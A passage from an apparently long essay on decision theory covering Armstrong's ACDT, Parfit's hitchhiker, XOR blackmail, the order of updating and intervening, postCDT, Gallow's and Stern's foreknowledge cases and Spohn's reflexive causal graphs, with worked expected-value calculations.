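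*Predictable Exploration* proposes another remedy for logical inductors. The agent decides using an inductor that has run for less time, so that others who run theirs for longer can foresee its experiments. Less computing time also makes the agent less intelligent, so the post suggests using a short run to choose a policy, which then determines the action.

A perfect predictor can hinder an agent's learning. *Stuck Exploration* (2020) considers a repeated form of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town. Suppose the traveller decides, as an experiment, not to pay the next time he is in town. If the driver is a perfect predictor, she foresees this and leaves him in the desert, which is very bad for him. Because he never reaches town, he never carries out the experiment, so his plan stays in force and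 she keeps leaving him behind.

The post proposes using a pseudo-random rule to tie the experiment to particular dates, so that the plan lapses whether or not the traveller carries it out. He still never observes himself refusing to pay in town. He could notice that he always pays there, and an EDT agent could infer from this that someone is probably predicting it, but an agent that regards itself as separate from the world could not make that connection directly. A commenter on *Stuck Exploration*, who credited ACDT with the idea, suggested randomising before each round and committing to the result before the predictor acts. The traveller would then update his probabilities after every round and never become certain of either choice. This gives the predictor a definite choice to forecast, but the choice is now made early enough to influence the forecast through ordinary causation.

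### Checking a graph against what the agent receives

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) proves that an agent somewhat like Armstrong's can learn successfully. The agent considers several hypotheses, called embedders, about where its action enters the world. One may put the action only in the agent's place, while another also puts it in the place of an opponent who is a copy of the agent. The agent discards hypotheses that fit its experience badly and acts on the best one left.

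An earlier version went wrong in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Playing against its copy, the agent sometimes acted on the hypothesis that its choice made no difference to the copy's, and both went straight. The agent's experience did not rule this hypothesis out, because the hypothesis correctly described the opponent as an identical agent. The revised version adds a test that compares, for each hypothesis, the expected utility of setting an action with the expected utility given that the agent takes it. These are roughly the values that CDT and EDT would assign. If they differ much under a hypothesis the agent is likely to use, the agent rejects that hypothesis.

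If the agent uses both tests, its average loss per round relative to always acting on the true hypothesis goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list and passes both tests, which is hard to guarantee. In the known small examples where the two values differ, another hypothesis is equally accurate and makes the values agree by including an acausal link through which the action influences the opponent.

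Such a test would help ACDT with Newcomb's problem. The graph without a link predicts that taking both boxes yields $1,000 plus the average value of box B. If box B is often full across all agents, those who take both boxes get far less than that, which counts against the graph. But the same test could mislead an agent in the smoking lesion problem. Smokers do worse than the correct causal graph predicts for someone who is made to smoke, so an agent that expected to fare as smokers do would reject the correct graph and add a link from smoking to the lesion.

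### Learning from other agents

The smoking case matters because most agents won't meet a predictor often enough to collect their own data, so they will have to learn from others. TDT and UDT assume that equivalent agents in equivalent situations get equivalent results. Armstrong's agent doesn't assume this because, like CDT, it separates its choice from everything that came before. It first has to learn that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own graph.

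With the usual prizes, the agent needs to learn very little before it should take one box. Suppose it has watched a predictor get 99% of other players right, and it gives probability s to the predictor being equally accurate about its own choice. Otherwise, its choice has no link to the forecast. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for q, and the agent should take one box if s is above 1 in 980.

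But records of other people also show that smokers usually have the lesion. The agent has deleted the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so its graph no longer explains this correlation. A new link from smoking to the lesion would explain it. No amount of data about who smokes, who has the lesion and who gets cancer can show which direction is right, because a graph with either arrow can produce the same frequencies.

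A randomised trial cannot separate the link that ACDT should keep, between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem, from the one it should drop, between smoking and the lesion. If a coin decided who smoked, smokers would have the lesion no more often than anyone else. The same trial with Newcomb's boxes would also find no link, as long as the predictor could not foresee the coin.

The agent's own repeated choices, made in its ordinary way, are more useful than other people's results. Someone who smokes on some days but not others, and has a scan every evening, will find that she either always has the lesion or never has it. If she plays repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B will change with her choice. She can therefore keep the link to the prediction and drop the link to the lesion. Results from other people who each chose only once don't show this difference. They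 may also be a biased sample, for instance if a predictor decides whose results the agent hears about.

### Uncertainty about one's own choice

Decision theorists have also considered agents who are unsure of the causal structure. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, values an option by averaging over causal hypotheses, each consisting of a graph and the objective chances that go with it. The reconstruction of ACDT uses the same formula, but Stern's graphs contain only causal arrows.

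Stern insists that the agent should average the values without first merging the probabilities. Suppose that X and Y are independent under each of two hypotheses. Under the first, X has a 40% chance and Y a 20% chance, and under the second, X has a 60% chance and Y an 80% chance. An agent who finds the hypotheses equally likely gives X a 50% chance, but learning that Y is true should raise this to 56%, because Y makes the second hypothesis more probable. X and Y are therefore correlated in her beliefs, although she is certain that neither affects the other. The same thing happened when the agent combined the two rows of the table. ACDT should not count a correlation as a sign of a link when it may come only from mixing two situations.

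Stern also responds to Meek and Glymour, who had suggested that causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether a decision is an intervention, an influence from outside the system that cuts the decision off from its usual causes. Stern argues that this varies from case to case and that the agent may not know whether she is intervening. A simple response would be to average the CDT and EDT values, weighted by her confidence that she is. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, she should then take both boxes only if she is about 99.9% sure that she is intervening. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for ACDT's link, but with a less accurate predictor.

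Stern rejects the simple average because it includes correlations that have nothing to do with the decision. In his example, Moriah is thinking of dyeing her skin yellow for a Halloween costume. People with yellowish skin are more likely to have an iron deficiency, which causes fatigue, and a strange obsession with Halloween, which makes other children shun them. Such an obsession might have influenced Moriah's decision, but an iron deficiency could not have. Stern therefore has her consider only what might have influenced her intention, so she should consider the risk of being shunned and ignore the risk of fatigue.

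An ACDT agent could use this to narrow its search by considering a link only if something might have influenced both the decision and the node at the other end. It could then rule out a link from the dye to an iron deficiency before it had any data, but not a link from smoking to the lesion, since the lesion might influence the intention to smoke. Stern accepts this result and argues that the correlation should then count against smoking, contrary to what most philosophers think.

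The reason a predictor makes mistakes also matters. Stern imagines one who is right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. Nothing in the agent's deliberation can make her an exception, so she should follow EDT. If the predictor instead failed on people whose decisions were independent of their past, she might be one of them. Both predictors could have the same record, so the agent would need to learn something about how the predictions work.

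### Problems that come only once

An agent that faces Newcomb's problem once, with no record of other players, must rely on its prior beliefs. If those priors are uniform, even an agent certain that a link exists has no reason to think box B is more likely to be full after one-boxing than after two-boxing, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. To one-box, it needs prior beliefs about the link's direction and strength as well as its existence.

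Armstrong suggests choosing the agent's priors by working backwards from what would convince a person. If some body of evidence would persuade us that an accurate predictor exists, the priors can lead the agent to give the linked graph a high probability when it sees that evidence. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) takes a different approach but similarly finds that one-boxing is better if the player believes that the predictor's data make it nearly omniscient. Armstrong also considers giving the agent formal statements about algorithms and their similarities, which would bring it closer to UDT. In either case, what the agent does in a one-off problem depends heavily on its priors.

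In acausal trade, an agent must always rely on its priors about whether the link exists, because whatever it does, it observes the same things with or without the link. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other, reasoning in a similar way, to do the same. Armstrong compares it to a Newcomb's problem in which the agent never sees the money, which goes to a charity that may not exist, and never finds out whether the predictor exists.

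Armstrong thinks an ACDT agent could learn to trade in this way only gradually. It would first have to meet enough predictors for links to them to become routine. It would then have to learn that hypothetical arguments tend to be right, and extend this to cases it could never check. He leaves open whether this difficulty is a fault in ACDT, since some people would prefer an agent that did not trade with partners it had no evidence of. The averaging version might trade anyway if the possible gain were large enough, but without feedback it could not correct a mistaken guess about what the other agent wanted.

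### Agents that learn a model containing themselves

ACDT begins with a causal graph and learns only which links to add. One commenter on Armstrong's post compared this with agents that learn their entire model of the world, such as Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The commenter said AIXI would learn to one-box if it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Some simple environments make the contents of box B depend on the agent's action, and nothing AIXI observes conflicts with them because it sees the contents only after it has acted.

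Armstrong agreed that the approaches were similar. He worried that an agent that had already learned about ordinary causes might spend a long time searching for a hidden mechanism behind the boxes. The commenter replied that an agent that understands physics knows its laws already "predict" everything the agent does, so the agent should not find a predictor in Newcomb's problem especially hard to understand.

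AIXI still treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and what it learns about either can change its beliefs about the other. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. It needs no arrow between the two choices because its beliefs already include the correlation. Meulemans and colleagues therefore describe its reasoning as evidential.

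Their main assumption is a "grain of truth": the agent gives some probability to the universe it is in, including the other agents and how they learn. Its predictions then converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly as well as it can by its own beliefs, including those about how its behaviour correlates with the others'. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) had proved a related result for agents that treat themselves as separate from the environment. Those agents approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, so they learn to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

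A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because each agent must be able to represent others that are as complex as itself and are trying to represent it in turn. Meulemans and colleagues guarantee it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Their idealised agent also gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones, so the agent expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings before it has observed anything. This source of priors is more general than Armstrong's suggestion and applies even when the agent never gets feedback. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs always include some correlation of this kind, but it may be too small to affect a particular choice.

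The equilibrium also depends on what each agent believes about actions it does not take, and those beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent accurately predicts what does happen. An agent that always defects may never learn what its copy would do if the agent cooperated, just as an agent that two-boxes for ten rounds learns nothing about what the box would contain if the agent one-boxed.

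## Choosing after an observation: Parfit's hitchhiker and the termite letter

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses before it sees what is in box B, but in some other problems it can already see what the predictor did. Armstrong discusses two of these in *ACDT*. He says, without showing the calculations, that an ACDT agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a CDT agent refuses, and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays. Both verdicts depend on whether the agent takes account of its observation before or after it sets its choice, which Armstrong leaves open.

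### The driver and the letter

In the version of Parfit's hitchhiker that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers him a lift to town if he will withdraw $1,000 there to pay her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and takes him only if she expects him to pay. Being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is in town, he has to decide whether to pay. A CDT agent refuses because paying gains him nothing. An EDT agent also refuses because, given that he is already in town, paying only makes him $1,000 poorer. The driver can foresee this, so travellers who follow either theory usually die in the desert.

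XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein, concerns a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter from the predictor. It sends the letter, which explains all this, only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both (the logical operation XOR). An EDT agent pays, since anyone who gets the letter and pays must have a sound house. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

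Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never makes a mistake. An owner who would pay loses $1,000 if her house is sound and $1,000,000 if it has termites, an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. An owner who would refuse loses $1,000,000 if her house has termites and nothing otherwise, an average of $10,000. The policy of refusing saves $990 on average and doesn't change the chance of termites.

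### Two orders of updating and setting

An agent that has observed something can combine the observation with its choice in two ways:

- **Rule A:** update on the observation, then set the choice and recompute everything downstream of it.
- **Rule B:** set the choice and recompute everything downstream of it, then condition on the observation.

Let o be the observation and let n describe everything that is not downstream of the choice. An option d is then worth:

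- under rule A: Σ Pr(n | o) × E[U | n, do(D = d)]
- under rule B: E[U | do(D = d), o]

Under rule A, the agent uses the observation only to update its beliefs about n. If it has observed something downstream of its choice, it recomputes that too, and the result may differ from what it saw.

The two rules rarely differ for a CDT agent. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, shows that they agree as long as the agent has no evidence about anything downstream of its choice. In a standard causal graph, the traveller reaches town before he decides and the letter arrives before the owner decides, so a CDT agent refuses to pay in both problems under either rule. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT's formula in the form of rule B, but both rules give the same result in the graphs they use for a CDT agent.

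An ACDT agent adds a link from its choice to the prediction. The prediction determines whether the traveller reaches town and partly determines whether the letter arrives, so in the agent's model its choice now affects what it has already observed. Armstrong's description of the procedure doesn't specify whether the agent updates on the observation before or after working out the effects of its choice.

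### Checking Armstrong's verdicts

The following derivation is not Armstrong's own. It assumes that the agent has found the right links, that the traveller can pay only if he reaches town, and that the owner can pay only if the letter arrives.

Under rule A, the traveller notes that he is in town, sets his choice to refusing, and recomputes the forecast. The driver has a 99% chance of foreseeing the refusal and leaving him behind, so refusing is worth −$990,000. Setting his choice to paying gives him a 99% chance of a lift that costs him $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying. Paying is therefore worth −$10,990, so he pays.

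Under rule B, he sets his choice to refusing and then considers only the 1% of cases in which he reaches town anyway, where he loses nothing. If he sets his choice to paying and conditions on reaching town, he loses $1,000, so he refuses. If the driver were infallible, nobody who refused would reach town, and the value of refusing under rule B would be undefined.

The owner's update on the letter depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. Suppose she thought it an even chance. The probability of termites given the letter is then

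(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%,

the same as before. Her choice has no link to the termites, so under rule A the 1% applies to both options. Refusing costs her $10,000 on average and paying costs $10,990, so she refuses. If her earlier expectations were different and the letter left her with a probability t of termites, refusing would be cheaper by (1 − t) × $1,000. The options tie only if she is certain that she has termites.

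Under rule B, she pays. She evaluates each option by setting her choice to it and conditioning on the letter. If she sets her choice to paying, the letter arrives only if the house is sound, so she loses $1,000. If she sets it to refusing, the letter arrives only if the house has termites, so she loses $1,000,000.

| | Rule A (update, then set) | Rule B (set, then condition) |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller pays | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
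| Traveller refuses | −$990,000 | $0 |
| Owner pays | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Owner refuses | −$10,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Rule A produces both of Armstrong's verdicts, while rule B gives the opposite verdict in each case. An agent who follows rule B does what an EDT agent does, because no arrow leads into the choice after the cut, so setting the choice is equivalent to observing it in the linked graph. Conditioning on the observation as well then gives EDT's formula.

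The narrower version of ACDT, which rules out a link to the termites, also needs rule A to avoid paying for the letter. Armstrong says an agent limited to this version would never pay, but the owner who paid under rule B had no such link in her graph either. She paid because she conditioned on the letter after setting her choice.

Armstrong's verdict on the traveller also depends on assuming that the traveller recomputes the driver's forecast from scratch. The traveller's graph might instead have a separate node for whether the driver reads him correctly. His choice doesn't influence that node, so under rule A he keeps what he learned about it from arriving. With this graph, he pays under rule A only if he had beforehand given himself more than about a 1% chance of paying. At 1%, his arrival makes it an even chance that she misread him, so paying and refusing are worth about the same.

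### The cost of rule A

The −$990,000 that the traveller assigns to refusing under rule A comes entirely from a 99% chance of dying in the desert. But he is already in town and can see that he survived. A causal theorist would say he is paying $1,000 to avoid a death he has already avoided.

The same thing happens in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take it alone on seeing it full. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. Under rule A, an agent with a link to the prediction leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million. Most people think it is rational to take both boxes here, but many also think the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the difference comes from how the two stories are told, since a traveller who refuses also betrays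 someone who saved his life.

Rule B has a drawback too, because an agent who follows it would pay not to see what is in box B. When the box is opaque, the agent takes only that box and can expect $990,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. When the agent can see that the box is full, it takes both. The predictor foresees this, so the agent can expect only about $11,000 from transparent boxes and would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection to EDT, and it also applies to rule B. Under rule A, the agent takes one box whether or not it can see inside, so it would pay nothing for a blindfold.

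In both of Armstrong's problems, rule A also picks the policy that does better on average. It does not always do so, because the agent still updates on anything its choice has no link to, such as the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging problem. This updating distinguishes ACDT from UDT.

### Houses that get no letter

Even under rule A, the owner refuses only if she has not linked her choice to the termites. Armstrong expects an ACDT agent to consider that link at first and to need more evidence than a CDT agent before refusing. Whether evidence corrects the mistake of linking them depends on which houses the agent sees.

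Suppose that 20,000 owners hear the rumour. Half of them would pay, half would refuse, and 1% of each group have termites.

| | Letter arrives | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | 9,900, all sound | 100, all with termites |
| Owners who would refuse | 100, all with termites | 9,900, all sound |

Among the 10,000 owners who receive a letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. Among the owners who don't receive one, those who would pay have termites and those who would refuse don't. Across all 20,000 houses, willingness to pay is uncorrelated with termites. The correlation among owners who receive a letter is a selection effect, because the termites and the owner's disposition both influence whether the predictor sends one.

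A learner who sees only letters can easily infer the wrong link. After five paid letters and five refused ones, the scoring method used earlier for Newcomb's problem favours a link between paying and having a sound house by 77 to 1. The owner's repeated choices do not help her correct this, although they did help to separate smoking from the lesion. If she hears a new rumour every year, pays in some years and refuses in others, and the predictor foresees each choice, she will find a sound house after every payment and termites after every refusal.

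The learner could instead allow for how the predictor selects the houses. A graph that links the choice only to the prediction then explains the letters as well as one with a link to the termites, so the learner can't tell from the letters alone which graph is right. It has to rely on the letter's text and the predictor's reputation for honesty, or examine houses that received no letter. For those houses, it also needs to know what the owners would have done, because none of them had to choose.

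Armstrong expects an agent with enough experience of such problems to find that assuming a link between its choice and the termites doesn't make its predictions more accurate. He is right if the agent has records of all the houses, since a single termite-free house whose owner would have refused to pay disproves the claim that refusing always means termites. Weaker links are harder to rule out, as they were with Newcomb's boxes.

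An agent that averages over graphs has as little room for error here as with the smoking lesion. Paying is better by $999,000 in the wrong graph, where paying guarantees a sound house and refusing guarantees termites, while refusing is better by only $990 in the correct graph. So even under rule A, the agent pays if it thinks the wrong graph is more than about 0.1% likely.

The selection effect is also a problem for attempts to derive CDT's advice from the idea that a choice is an intervention. These attempts assume that an agent's intervention is statistically independent of everything it doesn't affect. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern objects that the standard axiom of causal modelling doesn't guarantee this independence when the agent has evidence about something downstream of the choice. The owner's letter is evidence of this kind once her graph links the choice to the prediction.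 Her choice doesn't affect the termites, but given the letter, the two are perfectly correlated.

### postCDT

Scott Garrabrant's *postCDT* builds rule B into a decision theory. An agent has a causal graph in which some nodes have known values. It cuts the arrows into its action, then calculates expected utility given each possible action and the known values.

Garrabrant's example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. An ordinary causal graph has no loops, so if the twins share one, at least one twin's choice does not influence the other's. That twin will follow CDT and defect. The links that ACDT adds between the two choices would form a loop in a single graph, so the twins need different graphs.

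Garrabrant instead adds a node that both choices point to. Its value is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't, and the agent conditions on the value being 1. With the payoffs used earlier for twins who reason alike, the agent then gets $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. Both twins can use the same graph, and both cooperate.

The same device can connect a choice to a prediction of it. In the termite problem, a postCDT agent would add a node for whether the choice matches the forecast, assume its value is 1, and also condition on the letter. Given the letter and a decision to pay, the house must be sound, so the agent pays. With a similar graph, a traveller who is already in town refuses to pay. A commenter on Garrabrant's post found that postCDT does not behave optimally in Parfit's hitchhiker, although it improves as the number of logically connected copies of the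 agent grows.

Garrabrant was unenthusiastic about his own proposal, which he thought might be an unmotivated modification of EDT because the agent cuts the arrows into its own action but not those into its twin's. The commenter found it better motivated. He read the added node as representing a logical fact, and fixing its value as expressing the requirement that a computation give the same result wherever it runs.

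The commenter also suggested a repair for problems like the hitchhiker. The agent would find the observations that depend on predictions of its choice, treat them as unsettled, and choose a policy for what to do after each one. A traveller who did this would compare paying with refusing on arrival before taking his arrival into account, and would pay. The agent would no longer condition on exactly those observations that rule A recomputes.

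### Choosing with foreknowledge

Philosophers have discussed the order of updating and setting in stories about oracles and time travellers. Gallow calls a belief about the future "foreknowledge" if future events caused it, as when the belief is based on an oracle's report. In Armstrong's two problems, once the agent adds a link from its choice to the prediction, it has the same kind of evidence in its graph as someone who has consulted an oracle, even though nothing travels back in time.

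One of Gallow's cases closely resembles the termite letter. Santa has left two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy, which you want for yourself, and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, which doesn't affect who opens it. At first, you think all four combinations of where the toy is and where the sticker goes are equally likely. Then an oracle tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy.

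In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (published online in 2015 and in print in 2016), Hitchcock extended the interventionist reading of CDT to choices like this. Gallow formulates the resulting theory as rule B. If you set your choice to stickering your own gift and then condition on the oracle's report, you are certain to have the toy. If you set it to stickering your sister's gift, you are certain to have the coal. Under rule B, you should therefore sticker your own gift. Under rule A, you have a 50% chance of the toy after hearing the oracle, and the sticker can't change that, so you have no reason to prefer stickering one gift over the other.

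Gallow defends rule A here by imagining that your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own gift. If you could see inside both gifts, you would think the $90 was wasted whichever one held the toy. Someone who could see under the floorboards would think the same about the owner's $1,000.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern (2021) proposes a different way to update on evidence about the outcome of one's choice. In his main example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should smoke, because you already know your lungs will blacken. His rule, as Gallow formulates it, sets the foreknown fact as well as the choice, so that neither depends on its usual causes any longer. Under this rule, an agent using ACDT's linked graphs refuses to pay in both of Armstrong's problems. The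 traveller loses $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. For the owner, setting the letter's arrival removes its connection with the termites, so paying costs $11,000 on average and refusing costs $10,000. CDT gives the same verdicts, so the link to the prediction no longer affects the decision.

Gallow replies that you don't know your lungs would blacken even if you didn't smoke. If a friend hears the same report from the oracle, smokes and dies of cancer, his choice to smoke killed him. If only smoking blackens the lungs, then deciding not to smoke also gives you a reason to doubt the oracle. Gallow gives a simpler example: you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Stern's rule holds the $100 gain fixed, so it treats taking $1 as just as good as taking $100.

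Gallow also discusses a case with the structure of Parfit's hitchhiker. A pauper is about to go into battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it. The armour would cost his life savings, which are worth 1 unit to him, while his life is worth 10. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Under rule B, he takes his survival as given, so not buying is worth 11 and buying is worth 10, and he keeps his money. Under rule A, he recomputes his chances for each option, so buying is worth 9 and not buying is worth 2. He therefore buys the armour, as the traveller pays the driver.

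Gallow accepts rule A with an amendment. When the agent considers the option it will in fact take, it should hold everything as it actually is, including the foretold result. If the pauper is going to buy the armour, he will survive with it, so buying is worth 10, not 9. Since he doesn't yet know what he will do, he has to average over the possibilities, and buying is better only if he thinks he is more than 20% likely to buy. Gallow considers it a fault in CDT that its advice can depend on the agent's prediction of his own choice, but he doesn't think foreknowledge creates this fault, since it also occurs in Death in Damascus.

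With this amendment, a traveller whose graph links his choice to the forecast pays if he thinks there is more than a 1.1% chance he will pay. If he is sure he will pay, he now values paying at −$1,000, his actual loss, instead of −$10,990. But he still values refusing at −$990,000, because he imagines being left in the desert.

Gallow can defend the pauper's purchase by pointing out that the armour may save his life. The traveller's payment, however, does not cause his rescue, so a causal theorist can accept rule A for the pauper and still say that the traveller should refuse to pay. Anyone defending Armstrong's verdict must argue that the rescue depends on the payment in a way that matters for choice, even though the payment doesn't cause it.

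## Spohn's reflexive theory and causal decision theory with entanglement

Anyone who argues that the traveller should pay needs a reason to treat the driver's forecast as depending on the traveller's choice. An ACDT agent's only reason is that a graph linking the two fits its experience. Spohn's reflexive theory tries to derive the link from the causes of the agent's act, while causal decision theory with entanglement tries to derive it from a proof that two computations always give the same answer.

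The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made the causal proposal. He had been a two-boxer since 1976, but he came to see the usual defence, that the predictor rewards irrationality, as self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up their theory.

### Deciding and acting

Spohn's argument depends on separating an act from the decision to perform it. His graphs have action nodes for what the agent does and occurrence nodes for other events, such as the prediction. He adds decision nodes for the whole state of mind behind an act, which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. He calls a graph with decision nodes "reflexive", because an agent who uses it thinks about the causes of her own acts.

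The extra node makes a difference only if the agent's state of mind affects the world other than through her act. In a later grant proposal, *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn accepts that our states of mind affect nature almost entirely through what we do. Other people, however, can also read them in our words, faces and gestures.

### The toxin puzzle

Spohn's main example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward depends only on the scan, so she doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. But she can foresee that at noon she will have no reason to drink it, so it seems that she can't intend to.

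In an ordinary causal graph, drinking affects only how she feels, and the scan affects only the reward, so under CDT she should not drink. In a reflexive graph, the answer depends on when she decides. If she decides at noon, it is too late to influence the scan, and she should still refuse. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scan result and the drinking.

Suppose that the scanner is 99% accurate and she would pay $500 to avoid feeling ill. Her options before midnight are then worth:

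- decide to drink: 0.99 × $10,000 − $500 = $9,400
- decide not to drink: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

She therefore decides to drink, and at noon she does.

The obvious objection is that she could change her mind after midnight and save $500. Spohn replies that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so an agent who expects to decide again at noon has not yet decided. He allows that people change their minds, like a woman who sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later no longer wants to. But she could not have regarded her first decision as real while expecting to make a second. He adds that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning.

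However, unlike most such plans, drinking the toxin no longer looks sensible in the morning. A computer program could store its decision and look it up at noon. A person may be able to ignore a remembered decision, as she could a friend's advice. Spohn's graph is still correct for agents who can bind themselves in this way, but if people can't, it won't help them get the $10,000.

### The shadow arrow

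An ordinary graph leaves out the decision node. If the agent's early decision caused both the scan result and the drinking, the two are still correlated, and the graph needs an arrow to represent this. Spohn draws the arrow from the drinking to the scan and calls it a "shadow arrow", because it is only what remains of a common cause and does not mean that drinking at noon affects a scan at midnight.

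He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Suppose the agent's decision about the boxes causes both her choice and the prediction. Removing the decision node leaves a shadow arrow from the choice to the prediction, which gives the same graph that an ACDT agent learns. If the agent's decision leads to the matching prediction 99% of the time, CDT now assigns each option the same value as EDT does and recommends one-boxing.

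Spohn does not add such an arrow for every correlation. He illustrates this with three stories about smoking:

| What causes the cancer | Arrow from smoking to cancer | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Ordinary causal arrow | Abstain |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | None | Smoke |
| The desire to smoke, by a route other than smoking | Shadow arrow | Abstain |

The gene works like the lesion in the earlier problem. The agent's decision does not influence the gene and does not cause the cancer, either directly or through smoking, so Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that she should smoke. When the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, that desire is part of the decision situation, so the decision node is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Spohn concludes that a rational agent would not smoke or even have the desire to.

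That last piece of advice is hard to follow, because people usually can't drop a desire by deciding to. If the agent already has the desire and it has already caused the harm, abstaining only deprives her of a pleasure. A decision node contains the agent's desires and beliefs as well as her intention, and she has much less control over her desires and beliefs.

### Eells's graph

Ellery Eells had already used a separate node for the decision in 1982, and concluded that the agent should take both boxes. In his graph, an unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the agent's decision, and only the decision causes the choice. His argument for this conclusion is a form of the tickle defence. Once the agent knows her own decision situation, the choice and the prediction are uncorrelated from her point of view.

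Spohn accepts that two-boxing is rational in Eells's graph. He thinks the unknown cause is unnecessary, because the decision can itself be the common cause.

But Eells's argument also works in Spohn's graph. Once the agent knows what her decision is, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Spohn also adopts Eells's condition that she is certain of her own decision situation. He avoids Eells's conclusion by having her choose in the smaller graph, from which he has removed both the decision node and her certainty about it, because he holds that beliefs about which decision situation she is in play no part in working out what to decide. He and Eells therefore disagree both about which graph is right and about whether an agent may use her knowledge of her own decision while making it.

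### How Spohn removes a node

Spohn gives a general rule for removing a node C from a causal graph. All arrows between the remaining nodes stay. A new arrow from A to B appears, if there wasn't one already, in three cases:

- **C is between them:** A → C → B.
- **C is a common cause:** A ← C → B, and A comes before B.
- **C is linked to A through a shared effect:** A → D ← C → B, where A and D both come before B.

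The last case is less obvious. Suppose that a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and that an earthquake also causes a radio report. Someone who hears the alarm and learns that there was no burglar will suspect an earthquake and expect a report. If the graph leaves out the earthquake, it needs an arrow from the burglar to the report to represent this dependence.

Spohn proves that the smaller graph contains every arrow the remaining probabilities require. It contains no unnecessary arrows if the original probabilities are "faithful", meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Almost all assignments of probabilities to a graph are faithful.

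An arrow in a small graph may therefore stand for a common cause that the graph leaves out. If we remove air pressure from the barometer graph, and the needle falls before the storm, the rule adds an arrow from the needle to the storm. The arrow is useful for forecasting, but it would mislead someone who pushed the needle down with a finger. Spohn needs a reason to treat choices differently. He can argue that a finger moves the needle without changing the pressure, while an agent cannot perform an intentional act without the decision that causes it.

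The general rule does not produce one-boxing by itself. The prediction comes before the choice, so removing their common cause creates an arrow from the prediction to the choice. CDT cuts arrows into the choice, so it would cut this one and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn therefore changes the rule for the agent's own decision. The new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even those that occur before the act.

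Spohn defends the change by arguing that timing is irrelevant to the common cause. Suppose that the predictor reads the agent's decision and fills box B either an hour before she chooses or an hour after. Under the unchanged rule, the link from her choice to the contents would survive the cut only if the predictor filled the box afterwards. But in either case her decision causes both the choice and the contents, so he thinks that CDT should treat the two cases alike.

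Spohn also has to remove the decision node before he cuts, because cutting first would delete the arrow from the decision to the act. The decision would then no longer be a common cause, and removing it would leave no shadow arrow. The two orders reflect different ideas of what the agent controls. Removing the node first treats the decision as varying with the act, whereas cutting first treats the act as if it could vary while the decision stayed the same. Schwarz gives Spohn some support here by denying that a genuine choice must be an intervention in Pearl's technical sense.

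### What the graph leaves out

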